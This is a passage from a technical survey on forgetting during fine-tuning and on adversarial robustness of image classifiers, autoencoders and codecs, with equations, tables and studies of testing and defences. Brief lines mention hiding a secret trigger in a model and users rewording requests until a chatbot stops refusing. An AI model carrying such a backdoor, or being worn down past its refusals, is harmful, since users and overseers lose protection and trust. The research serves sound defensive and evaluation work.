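Another way to describe the difference between the methods is by the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Supervised training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to any output in the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, which penalises the model for producing outputs that are improbable under the target. By the usual reasoning, supervised training should forget less, because it has to cover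 the whole target, while reinforcement learning can concentrate on one part of it.

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, contrary to the usual reasoning. They represented old and new behaviour as two separate bell curves. When the model was a single bell curve, supervised training forgot less, as the usual reasoning predicts. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new behaviour, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under supervised training and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. They then gave the model two curves, one already close to the old behaviour. Supervised training now lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost unchanged. When the new behaviour was very far from the old, the model began to forget even under reinforcement learning.

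Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a similar two-part model mathematically. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour. In the simplest case, old and new outputs never coincide, and the model already describes each kind perfectly. Supervised training on new data alone then has the loss

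$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}.$$

The loss falls from 1.39 nats at $\beta=0.75$ to zero at $\beta=0$, so training removes the old behaviour entirely, even though the model had described it perfectly. With the reinforcement objective, the best value of $\beta$ equals the share of old behaviour in the target.

This comparison changes both the direction of the KL divergence and the target, since only the reinforcement target includes old behaviour. If both objectives use the same mixed target, their formulas give the same best $\beta$. In this model, the direction of the KL divergence therefore matters less than whether the target contains any old behaviour. The model also treats old and new behaviour as competing outputs in one distribution, but in practice much forgetting appears on prompts unrelated to the new task, where the two compete less directly.

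### Replaying old data and penalising KL divergence

Replay mixes old training data with the new so that the training target includes the old behaviour again. In the two-part model, if a fraction $\lambda$ of the supervised data is old, the best $\beta$ rises from zero to $\lambda$. However, few companies publish their models' training data, so most developers don't have the old data to replay.

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used a public collection of web pages as a substitute. They combined this with a KL penalty, which adds

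$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{fine-tuned model}\,\|\,\text{original model})$$

to the training loss on the new task. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The researchers fine-tuned four Qwen 2.5 models with LoRA on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, with 1,000 examples per task. They measured learning by how closely the model's text matched a reference text, and forgetting on the same six benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues.

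The table shows averages over the four models, in points. "Replay" is the number of web texts for each new example.

| Replay | KL penalty $\beta$ | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

In the first row, the LoRA adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the original models, but the fine-tuned models still lost 15.4 points on average. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, lost 20.9 points and scored below the original 1.5-billion-parameter model.

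Replay and a weak penalty together reduced forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing the gain on the new task. This used three web texts for every new example, which makes training take about four times as much compute. With one web text per new example, training takes twice as much compute, and forgetting is 5.5 times lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The KL penalty also requires running the original model at each step, but LoRA does not require keeping a second copy in memory, because switching the adapter off restores the original.

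A stronger penalty reduces how much the model learns from the new task. A penalty of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting but reduced the gain on the new task by about a quarter, and a penalty of 0.1 reduced it by nearly three quarters. All of these results come from one model family and short writing tasks. The gains were also small on a text-similarity score that started at about 81, so they may not show whether the models wrote noticeably better headlines.

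### What the remedies cost when a model learns new facts

Padmanabhan and colleagues had less success with a KL penalty. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5 7B on the news stories, in percent.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
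| With a KL penalty of 0.1 | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| On the model's own rephrasings | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| With a lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

A penalty of 0.1 had little effect on either learning or forgetting here, although the same value nearly stopped learning in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. The two studies differ in their data, the number of weights trained and possibly the scaling of the penalty. A developer therefore has to tune the penalty for each project.

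Having the original model rewrite the documents in its own words didn't help either. Its rephrasings were out of date once training began, like the pre-generated answers that Chen and colleagues tested. They also contained facts to which the model assigned low probability, because the training was meant to teach them.

Context distillation worked best. The original model reads the beginning of a document and predicts each token of the next sentence. The model in training gets the same sentence without the beginning and learns to match the original model's probabilities, which it can do only by absorbing the information in the beginning. The training target is therefore the original model's behaviour with extra information, rather than the exact words of the document.

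The comparison favours this method somewhat. For context distillation and the lower learning rate, the researchers tried several learning rates and chose the best one that lowered each of the three old abilities by no more than about 5 points. They didn't tune the other remedies this way. They also chose using the same benchmarks reported in the table, so a fresh test would probably show slightly larger losses. Simply lowering the learning rate did surprisingly well, and it's the easiest remedy to try first. It kept most of the old abilities but lost 4.6 points on the new facts.

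### Retention losses for image models

Diffusion models have their own form of replay. When DreamBooth teaches a model a new lamp, the original model supplies the general lamp images for training. Written in terms of noise estimates, the training loss with this prior-preservation term is

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2+\lambda\,\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,c')\|^2 .$$

In the first term, $x_t$ is a photograph of the new lamp with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $c$ is its prompt. In the second, $x'_t$ is an image of an ordinary lamp with noise $\epsilon'$ added, and $c'$ is a prompt such as "a lamp". The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the ordinary lamps count in the loss.

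Laria and colleagues, who measured how customisation affects unrelated images, propose a drift-correction loss that compares the model with its original:

$$\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x'_t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,c')\|^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ is the original model's noise estimate, and $x'_t$ and $c'$ are a noisy image and a prompt on which the two models should agree. Drift correction uses the original model's estimate as its target, while prior preservation uses the true noise. Suppose the true noise at one pixel is 1.0 and the original model estimates 0.8. Prior preservation pulls the estimate towards 1.0, even if the model hasn't changed. Over many images these pulls would largely cancel out, but with a small set the model can lower its loss by memorising the images, which makes it drift from the original. Drift correction is zero when the two models' estimates agree and otherwise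 pulls the fine-tuned model's estimate back to 0.8.

The same retention loss kept customised models closer to the original in the earlier comparison of colour and texture. That comparison measured only retention, so a developer also has to check how well the model draws the new lamp. Preserving how the model draws ordinary lamps is likely to conflict somewhat with learning the new one, because "a lamp" and the prompt for the new lamp depend on many of the same weights.

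The company in the invented example could use the same idea by adding the term $\lambda\|A_1(x)-A_0(x)\|^2$ for old-camera photographs while it fine-tunes the autoencoder on new-camera photographs. Replay with noise-free reference images would let the autoencoder improve on old photographs too, but the frozen classifier might handle the improved images less well. The old photographs used in training must not come from the 10,000 test images, or the company would be testing the autoencoder on images whose outputs it was trained to preserve.

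## Why a model can pass on ordinary inputs and fail on adversarial ones

A retention loss on old-camera photographs keeps the company's autoencoder close to the original on such photographs, and the 10,000 test images can confirm this. But neither the training nor the test covers images that no camera on the belt would produce, so a model can pass every test on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that someone has searched for in order to break it.

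### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 benign test inputs. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

This bound holds for inputs drawn at random from the same source as the test set, but an adversary chooses inputs deliberately. A 32 by 32 pixel image with three colour channels has 3,072 values. If each value can move by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, the image has about $10^{3780}$ versions. The model could fail on vast numbers of them without a measurable rise in its failure rate on ordinary inputs, because ordinary use would almost never produce them. An adversary needs to find only one version that makes the model fail, and can then use it repeatedly.

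Clean accuracy and robust accuracy differ in the same way. For a classifier $C$ and $N$ test images $x_i$ with right labels $y_i$, they are

$$\text{clean}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{robust}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[C(x_i+\delta)=y_i].$$

Robust accuracy is still an average over images, but an image counts as right only if the classifier is right on every version of it within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Testers can't check every version, so they search for one that fails. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, keeping the total change within the budget. A search can miss failures, so it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

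A model's accuracy on ordinary inputs can be far higher than its accuracy on adversarial ones. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It classified 94.77% of the test images correctly, but only 22.15% after PGD had altered them. The same work compares six versions of the classifier trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The versions differed in whether and how training limited each layer's sensitivity. Their clean accuracy was between 99.25% and 99.41%, but their accuracy under PGD ranged from 2.4% to 47.9%.

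### A linear example

In a linear model, fine-tuning can create such a gap without changing any benign output. Let the original model's output be $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning adds a vector $v$ to the weights, so the new output is $(w+v)\cdot x$. Every entry of $v$ is either 0.01 or −0.01, and $v$ is orthogonal to every benign image, so $v\cdot x=0$ for those images.

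This could happen if, for example, every benign image were a picture 16 pixels wide and 32 high, stretched to double its width by repeating each pixel. If $v$ has 0.01 for the left pixel of each identical pair and −0.01 for the right one, the two contributions always cancel. The original and fine-tuned models then give exactly the same output for every benign image, so every distance metric is zero, however many of these images the developer tests.

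Now let an adversary make each left pixel 8 steps brighter and each right pixel 8 steps darker, which adds faint vertical stripes. All 3,072 contributions from $v$ have the same sign, and the output shifts by

$$v\cdot\delta=3{,}072\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 0.96 .$$

The original weights may also respond to the stripes, but they do so equally in both models, so fine-tuning accounts for the difference of 0.96. The importance of that difference depends on the size of the outputs. If a positive output means "mug", a photograph that scored 0.5 could drop to −0.46 under the opposite stripes and no longer be classified as a mug, while one that scored 10 would keep its classification.

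If the tester instead moves each pixel value up or down by 8 steps at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift is

$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times 0.01\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 0.017 .$$

Adding random noise to the test images would therefore not reveal the problem. To produce even half the adversarial shift, three-quarters of the noise's signs would have to match those of $v$, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{166}$.

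The ratio between the two shifts is $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) proves that, for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, the random noise needed to change the answer is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the decision boundary, where $d$ is the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives a similar result for non-linear classifiers whose boundary is not too curved. In the example, random noise would have to move each pixel value by more than 440 steps to have the same effect as the stripes, but the scale has only 255.

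An adversary doesn't need to control every direction either. According to *Robustness of classifiers*, an adversary who can search only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$ needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the smallest possible one. With 100 directions out of 3,072, that is 5.5 times.

### What carries over to deep networks

Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, although they do not contain exact pairs of pixels. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95%. Benign images still vary slightly in the other directions, if only because of camera noise, so a vector like $v$ would change their outputs slightly. With random noise of 2 steps per pixel value,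 the outputs in the linear example would typically change by about 0.004. A precise comparison of outputs might detect this, but a count of changed categories almost certainly would not.

The linear example also leaves open where $v$ came from. Fine-tuning on benign images alone could not have produced it, for the same reason that training on $(1,0)$ left the second weight of the two-weight model unchanged. Melamed and colleagues analyse this for a network with one hidden layer,

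$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x),$$

in which training changes only the weight vectors $w_i$. Each training step adds multiples of the training images to these vectors. If all the training images lie in one linear subspace, the part of each vector orthogonal to that subspace keeps the random value it had before training. The trained network is therefore sensitive to changes that its training data never contained.

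They prove that this sensitivity is large. The gradient of the output in the directions orthogonal to the data is almost certainly at least $\sqrt{k\ell/(2md)}$, where $\ell$ is the number of those directions and $k$ is the number of neurons active for a given image. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are orthogonal, this is about 0.35. The stripes in the linear example have a total length of 1.74. A perturbation of that length in the worst orthogonal direction could shift the output by about 0.6 if the network stayed linear over that distance.

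A second theorem gives a single direction that can change the network's answer for any image in the subspace. For a network with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ input values, it requires at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$ orthogonal dimensions. With 3,072 input values, only networks with eight or fewer hidden neurons can meet this condition. The researchers call the condition a limitation of their proof technique. They also ran experiments on larger networks, including three-layer networks trained on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. Starting these networks from smaller random weights made them harder to fool with perturbations orthogonal to the data, but had almost no effect on their robustness to perturbations within the subspace.

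Fine-tuning on benign images is therefore unlikely to add a vector like $v$ directly. Fine-tuning on images from a different source, such as the company's new-camera photographs, could add one because they may vary in directions that the old images don't. In a deep network, fine-tuning could also change the response to an orthogonal perturbation indirectly. Even if the orthogonal parts of the first layer stay the same, changes elsewhere can alter which neurons are active and how strongly they affect the output.

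It is unclear how far the theory extends beyond linear subspaces. Photographs probably lie near a curved surface, a case that Melamed and colleagues leave open. In a deep network, the most damaging direction can differ from one image to the next, so adversaries often run a separate search for each image.

Adversarial inputs can also exploit directions in which benign images already vary. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, use a model from earlier work in which a classifier averages many features that are each only weakly related to the label. Suppose there are 3,072 features, each with random variation of standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.042 in the direction of the right label. A single feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them gives the right answer 99% of the time. An adversary who shifts every feature by 0.084 in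 the wrong direction reduces accuracy to 1%. Benign images vary by far more than that in each feature, but their features almost never all shift against the label at once.

Li and colleagues also use this model to argue that full fine-tuning allows a classifier to rely on even weaker features. This step seems mistaken. In their calculation, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which cannot change a linear classifier's answers, yet their formula gives a different accuracy because it treats two copies of the same feature as independent. Their argument about the original classifier does not depend on this step.

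*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". The dimension of this set is orders of magnitude higher than that of the human concept. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts as cats an enormous number of images that people would not, including some that look like noise. This mismatch remained exponential even in the most robust networks studied. The linear example has a simple version of it, because the benign images occupy 1,536 dimensions while the inputs with an output above 1 occupy all 3,072.

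### Three routes to failure

A fine-tuned model can fail on adversarial inputs because it inherited a weakness from the original model, fine-tuning introduced a change that the benign test did not detect, or someone hid a trigger in it.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can't reveal a weakness that both share. In the linear example, fine-tuning that perfectly preserves behaviour also preserves $w\cdot\delta$, the inherited part of the response to a perturbation. The CIFAR-10 classifier that PGD reduced to 22% accuracy had not been fine-tuned, so an exact copy would have a distance of zero from the original and the same weakness. The same applies to LLaVA, which an attacker could manipulate through its original CLIP encoder.

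The new part of the response is $v\cdot\delta$. Li and colleagues tracked the robustness of 231 image classifiers during fine-tuning with seven methods. They measured robustness using PGD with a budget of only 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy rose quickly to about 90% with full fine-tuning and with three methods that train only a small part of the model. Accuracy under PGD rose to about 25% after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10%. A developer who kept training because clean accuracy was still improving would have ended up with a less robust classifier.

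The experiment shows that clean and robust accuracy can move in opposite directions within one training run. It doesn't show how often narrow fine-tuning weakens a model that can already perform its task, because these classifiers were learning new categories and had no earlier answers on the task to preserve.

Testing on unusual but natural images does not reveal the problem either. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested them on others, such as photographs. Accuracy levelled off lower on the other styles than on the training style, but it largely followed ordinary accuracy and did not fall steeply as it did under PGD. Inputs far from the fine-tuning data are still worth testing for spillover, but they can't replace a search for adversarial inputs.

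Someone can train a model to behave normally unless an input contains a secret trigger, which an ordinary test set is very unlikely to include.

To separate inherited weaknesses from new ones, a developer has to attack the original and fine-tuned models under the same limits. The search for adversarial perturbations has to be run separately on each model, since a perturbation that works on one may not work on the other.

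### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

An experiment on machine unlearning shows that a model's answers on adversarial inputs can have little effect on its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples, for instance because someone asked a company to delete them. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) wanted a ResNet-18 classifier to forget a random 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images it had trained on.

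For each of these 5,000 images, they used PGD to search for a nearby version that the classifier misclassified, starting with a small perturbation budget and doubling it until the search succeeded. They then labelled the altered image with the classifier's wrong prediction, so an altered cat image classified as "dog" was labelled "dog". Adversarial fine-tuning, a common defence, would have used the correct label, "cat".

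The researchers fine-tuned the classifier for 20 passes through only these 5,000 images, all of which had wrong labels. It lost some accuracy on the ordinary test images but remained noticeably accurate. To find out why, they repeated the training with other combinations of images and labels.

| Training image | Training label | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial version | The classifier's own wrong answer | Some loss |
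| Adversarial version | A different wrong answer | Much larger loss |
| Original image | The wrong answer for its adversarial version | Much larger loss |
| Original image | A different wrong answer | Much larger loss |
| Random change of the same size | The wrong answer for the adversarial version | Much larger loss |

So neither wrong labels nor small changes to the images are harmless in general. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain that in the first row, the classifier already gave the wrong answers, so training only made it more confident of them. In the other rows, most labels contradicted what the classifier had learned, so fitting them required larger changes to the weights.

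A further test supports this explanation. It used a version of the full unlearning method for cases where the rest of the training data is unavailable. When the researchers used the classifier's own adversarial examples to forget 10% of the images, test accuracy was 91.67%, compared with 94.33% for a classifier retrained from scratch without those images. Accuracy fell to 90.56% when they instead used adversarial examples made for separately trained classifiers of the same design, which the classifier undergoing unlearning didn't always get wrong. When they forgot half of the training images, accuracy was 89.43% with the classifier's own adversarial examples and 83.61% with the others.

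The classifier's learned function thus already included the wrong answers near benign images, and reinforcing them did limited damage to its answers on ordinary images. When the researchers added the mislabelled examples to the full training set, test accuracy was about the same as after further training on the correct data alone. A developer who checked only test accuracy could not have told these two models apart, although one had trained on thousands of deliberately wrong answers.

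Test accuracy alone can't show whether this training also made the classifier easier to fool. But benign and adversarial behaviour aren't completely independent. The adversarial examples lay very close to the training images, and fine-tuning on them lowered the classifier's confidence on the images it was meant to forget, as intended. Measuring confidence on those images would have detected a change that test accuracy mostly missed.

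### Early attacks on autoencoders

Most early work on adversarial inputs concerned classifiers, whose answers can be clearly wrong. With an autoencoder, an attacker can try to make the output resemble a completely different picture. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) attempted this without changing the models' weights. They attacked variational autoencoders, whose encoders produce a probability distribution over latents instead of a single latent.

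Their attack starts from an original image $x$ and a target image. It searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\Delta(z_a,z_t)+c\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $z_a$ is the latent representation of the altered image, $z_t$ is that of the target, $\Delta$ measures the difference between them, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours small perturbations. The researchers used 25 pairs of images from MNIST and 25 from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and tried 100 values of $c$ for each pair.

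Perturbations small enough to fool a classifier left the autoencoder's output almost unchanged. The attacker had to change the input heavily to bring the output close to the target, and each improvement required a roughly proportional increase in the perturbation. For some pairs of original input and target, the changed input still resembled the original while the output was recognisably similar to the target.

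Classifiers turned out to follow the same proportional pattern internally, but they then convert their scores into probabilities. If the gap between two categories' scores moves steadily from 2 to −2, the probability of the first category falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the answer switches to the second category when the gap passes 0.

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) attacked variational autoencoders and a related type of model on the image datasets MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. They tried attacks through the latents, an added classifier and the reconstructed image. Tabacof and colleagues had managed only to blur the output when they targeted it directly, but Kos and colleagues found a similar attack very successful. The resistance that Tabacof and colleagues reported may therefore have depended partly on how they searched for adversarial inputs.

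Both studies used small images and old models, so their results can't replace measurements on modern codecs. But they are relevant to the company's system, in which a classifier reads the autoencoder's output. An attacker only has to alter the cleaned image enough to change the classifier's answer, which may take a much smaller perturbation than turning a mug into a convincing jar.

### Do such inputs occur in practice?

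If nobody outside the company can alter the photographs or has anything to gain from a wrong category, the company's autoencoder is unlikely ever to receive a carefully calculated pattern of stripes. The photographs go straight from the cameras to the software, and random noise has practically no chance of producing the pattern. In that case, benign tests deserve most of the effort.

Some natural disturbances are not random. In the linear example, a camera fault that made every left-hand column of pixels 16 steps brighter than its neighbour would shift the output by 0.96, the same amount as the adversary's stripes. The calculation for random signs can't rule out failures from regular patterns like this, so the company should include known camera faults in its tests.

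The objection is much weaker if outsiders supply the images. Suppose the company starts to accept photographs from sellers, who pay lower fees in some categories. A seller then has a reason to search for an image that the system wrongly puts in a category with lower fees. Kos and colleagues describe a similar situation for compression. An attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a website, and somebody compresses it and sends it to a friend, whose decoder turns it into a different picture, such as a request for money. This scenario is hypothetical and assumes the attacker has a copy of the autoencoder.

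An adversarial perturbation also has to survive any processing applied to the image before it reaches the model. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) starts from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie outside the subspace of natural images, in a region where the training objective barely constrains the network's behaviour. JPG compression can remove part of the perturbation and move the image back towards the subspace of natural images. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker who knows about the compression can search for a perturbation that survives it.

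Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret only partly protects a model from attack. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues note that adversarial examples made for one model mostly work on others, especially if the models have the same architecture. If a company fine-tunes a publicly available model, an attacker can download the original and search it for weaknesses. The better the fine-tuning preserved the original's behaviour, the more likely those attacks are to work on the new model. An attacker may not need the weights of a public chatbot, since any user can keep rewording a request until the model stops refusing.

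## Testing and improving robustness while keeping clean performance

Once sellers can upload their own photographs, the company needs an adversarial test of both autoencoders alongside the clean one.

### Adding an adversarial test to the comparison

The tester first fixes the perturbation budget, for the same reason the company fixed its margin before the clean test. Robust accuracy can only be interpreted with a stated budget, because every classifier fails if an attacker can replace the whole picture. Budgets of 2/255 or 4/255 suit cases where a person also sees the image and would notice a larger change. If nobody looks at the uploads, the tester should try larger budgets too.

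The search is then a bounded optimisation problem. For an autoencoder $A$, a classifier $C$ and a photograph $x$ with the right category $y$, it looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(C(A(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

where the loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives the right category a lower probability. The perturbation $\delta$ goes into the photograph itself, and the search has to take account of everything between there and the final answer, including any resizing or added noise. A search on the classifier alone would miss failures that the autoencoder causes. A search on the autoencoder alone would find changes that may not affect the classifier.

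Searching takes many runs of the pipeline for each image, so testers often use a subset of the images. Schlarmann and colleagues also saved time by running a quick search first, then a slower, more precise one only on the images that had withstood it. In the following invented results, the company tests 1,000 of its photographs.

| | Original autoencoder | Fine-tuned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.0% | 93.8% |
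| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 41.0% | 29.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and robust accuracy by 12 points. If 180 photographs withstood the search only with the original autoencoder and 60 only with the fine-tuned one, the paired standard error is 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the drop. The original autoencoder's column also shows that most of the weakness existed before fine-tuning.

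A search can miss failures, so the difference could also mean that the search worked better on one model than on the other. The tester can run the search for longer to see whether accuracy keeps falling, and can try the perturbations found for each model on the other. The tester can also raise the perturbation budget until the search is allowed to turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then be zero, and if it isn't, the search is faulty.

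### How weak tests overstate robustness

Early tests of diffusion purifiers show how misleading a faulty search for adversarial perturbations can be. A purifier adds noise to an incoming image to drown out any perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before the image goes to a classifier. The tests suggested that this worked very well. But an efficient search needs the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the classifier's output, and testers approximated it because calculating it through dozens of denoising steps can take more memory than a graphics card has.

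In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) repeated the tests with better gradients. Where memory allowed, they calculated the gradient directly through the whole defence. Otherwise they used a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. DISCO is a purifier that doesn't use diffusion.

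| Defence | With the earlier gradients | With Lee and Kim's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

Both columns cover the same defences. Earlier tests of DiffPure computed gradients with a numerical solver whose errors can send the search in the wrong direction. Earlier tests of the other three defences replaced the purifier's gradient with a simple stand-in.

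A fifth defence, SODEF, seemed to raise a classifier's robust accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%. When tested with direct gradients, the defended classifier's accuracy was 49.3%, lower than without the defence.

A separate problem is that a diffusion purifier adds different noise on every run, so a perturbation that works once may fail the next time. Lee and Kim averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step of a PGD search. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.8% under this search and 63.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks often used on ordinary classifiers. Lee and Kim therefore recommend the averaged search for diffusion purifiers. Even the lower figures they report are only upper limits on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could reduce them further.

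The same error can affect a comparison between an original and a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning makes a model's gradients less informative, a gradient-based search finds fewer failures, so the model seems to have become more robust.

### How much learned codecs amplify a perturbation

A codec has no right category to lose, so its robustness needs a different measure. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, measure how much a codec magnifies a change in its input. Let $x^*$ be the altered version of an image $x$, and let $\hat{x}^*$ and $\hat{x}$ be the codec's reconstructions of the two. Then

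$$\Delta\mathrm{PSNR}=\mathrm{PSNR}(x,x^*)-\mathrm{PSNR}(\hat{x},\hat{x}^*)=10\log_{10}\frac{\|\hat{x}^*-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x^*-x\|^2}.$$

At 0 dB, the reconstructions differ by as much as the inputs do. A positive value means the codec has amplified the change, by a factor of ten in squared error for every 10 dB.

They tested 13 versions of eight codec designs on Kodak, a standard set of photographs. They limited the mean squared change to the input to 0.0001, a PSNR of 40 dB. This is a typical change of about 2.5 steps out of 255, though individual pixels could change by more because the limit applies to the average. The codecs amplified the error by between 10.22 and 20.55 dB (ΔPSNR). A well-known 2018 design by Ballé and colleagues, in the version trained to minimise squared error, had a ΔPSNR of 11.38 dB. Its squared error was therefore about 14 times as large in the output as in the input,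 and the PSNR between the original and altered photographs' reconstructions was only 28.6 dB. At 20.55 dB, the factor is about 113. However, the codecs tended to suppress random noise of the same size.

File sizes grew too, because the codecs' probability models predicted the altered latents badly. Sizes increased by 4% to 18% in 12 of the 13 versions, but one codec needed more than twice as many bits (0.85 per pixel instead of 0.40). Checking only the decoded pictures would have missed these increases.

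Codecs set to higher quality were more vulnerable. Chen and Ma suggest that the coarser rounding at low quality removes part of the perturbation along with fine detail. The strength of the search also mattered. Three fast methods found only 8 to 9 dB of amplification in the 2018 codec, less than the slower search found in either version of that codec.

ΔPSNR compares a codec's outputs only with each other. A codec that returned the same grey image for every input would get the best possible score, so a report of ΔPSNR should also include a result for fidelity on clean inputs.

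### Adversarial fine-tuning of a codec

Chen and Ma then fine-tuned four of the designs to make them more robust. Each training step took eight small pieces of images, searched for a damaging perturbation of each, and updated the encoder and decoder to compress the altered pieces well. The training target was the altered piece, so the codec learned to reproduce the perturbation at its original size instead of removing it. The search took 22 seconds per step, so the 1,000 training steps took about six hours on one graphics card.

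The table shows the amplification at 40 dB before and after fine-tuning, averaged over six quality levels and two versions of each codec, one trained for squared error and one for a similarity index.

| Codec | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé 2016 | 17.29 dB | 11.54 dB |
| Ballé 2018 | 13.80 dB | 9.79 dB |
| Minnen | 12.68 dB | 8.90 dB |
| Cheng 2020 | 16.13 dB | 10.60 dB |

The improvement is large, but the 2018 codec still multiplies the squared error by about 9.5, down from 24.

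The codec's performance on clean images after training depended on the size of the training perturbations. With the same 40 dB perturbations as in the test, the 2018 codec's curve of quality against file size roughly matched the original's. Training with perturbations ten times as large in squared error made the codec more robust, but it compressed clean images noticeably worse, especially at high quality. Chen and Ma show the clean results only as average curves, with no margin or paired test. These curves support the claim that the codec trained with 40 dB perturbations was about as good as before on average, but not that its outputs stayed the same. Since training changed both the encoder and the decoder, a developer with an archive of compressed images should also check that the new decoder can still read them.

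Another defence works without changing the weights. The encoder compresses eight flipped and rotated versions of the image and keeps the one whose reconstruction is closest to the input. This reduced amplification in the 2018 codec to 8.60 dB, slightly better than fine-tuning, with no loss on clean images. But it multiplies the computation needed for encoding, and a search that accounted for all eight orientations might find stronger perturbations.

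Fine-tuning also helped with repeated compression, an ordinary use that the codec's training had not included. After 50 rounds, images from the original 2018 codec had severe distortions that looked much like those from adversarial inputs. The fine-tuned codec greatly reduced them.

### A robust encoder that keeps its clean output

Images from a codec usually go to a person, who can tolerate small changes. A robust CLIP encoder for LLaVA has to keep its clean output nearly the same, and Schlarmann and colleagues trained for this with a method they call FARE. With $\phi_0$ as the original encoder and $\phi_1$ as the fine-tuned one, the loss for an image $x$ is

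$$L(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon}\|\phi_1(z)-\phi_0(x)\|^2 .$$

Training finds the allowed version $z$ of an image whose new embedding is furthest from the clean image's original embedding, then reduces the distance between the two embeddings. The clean image is itself an allowed version, so its embedding can't have moved by more than $\sqrt{L(x)}$. The same loss term therefore trains for robustness and limits change on clean images.

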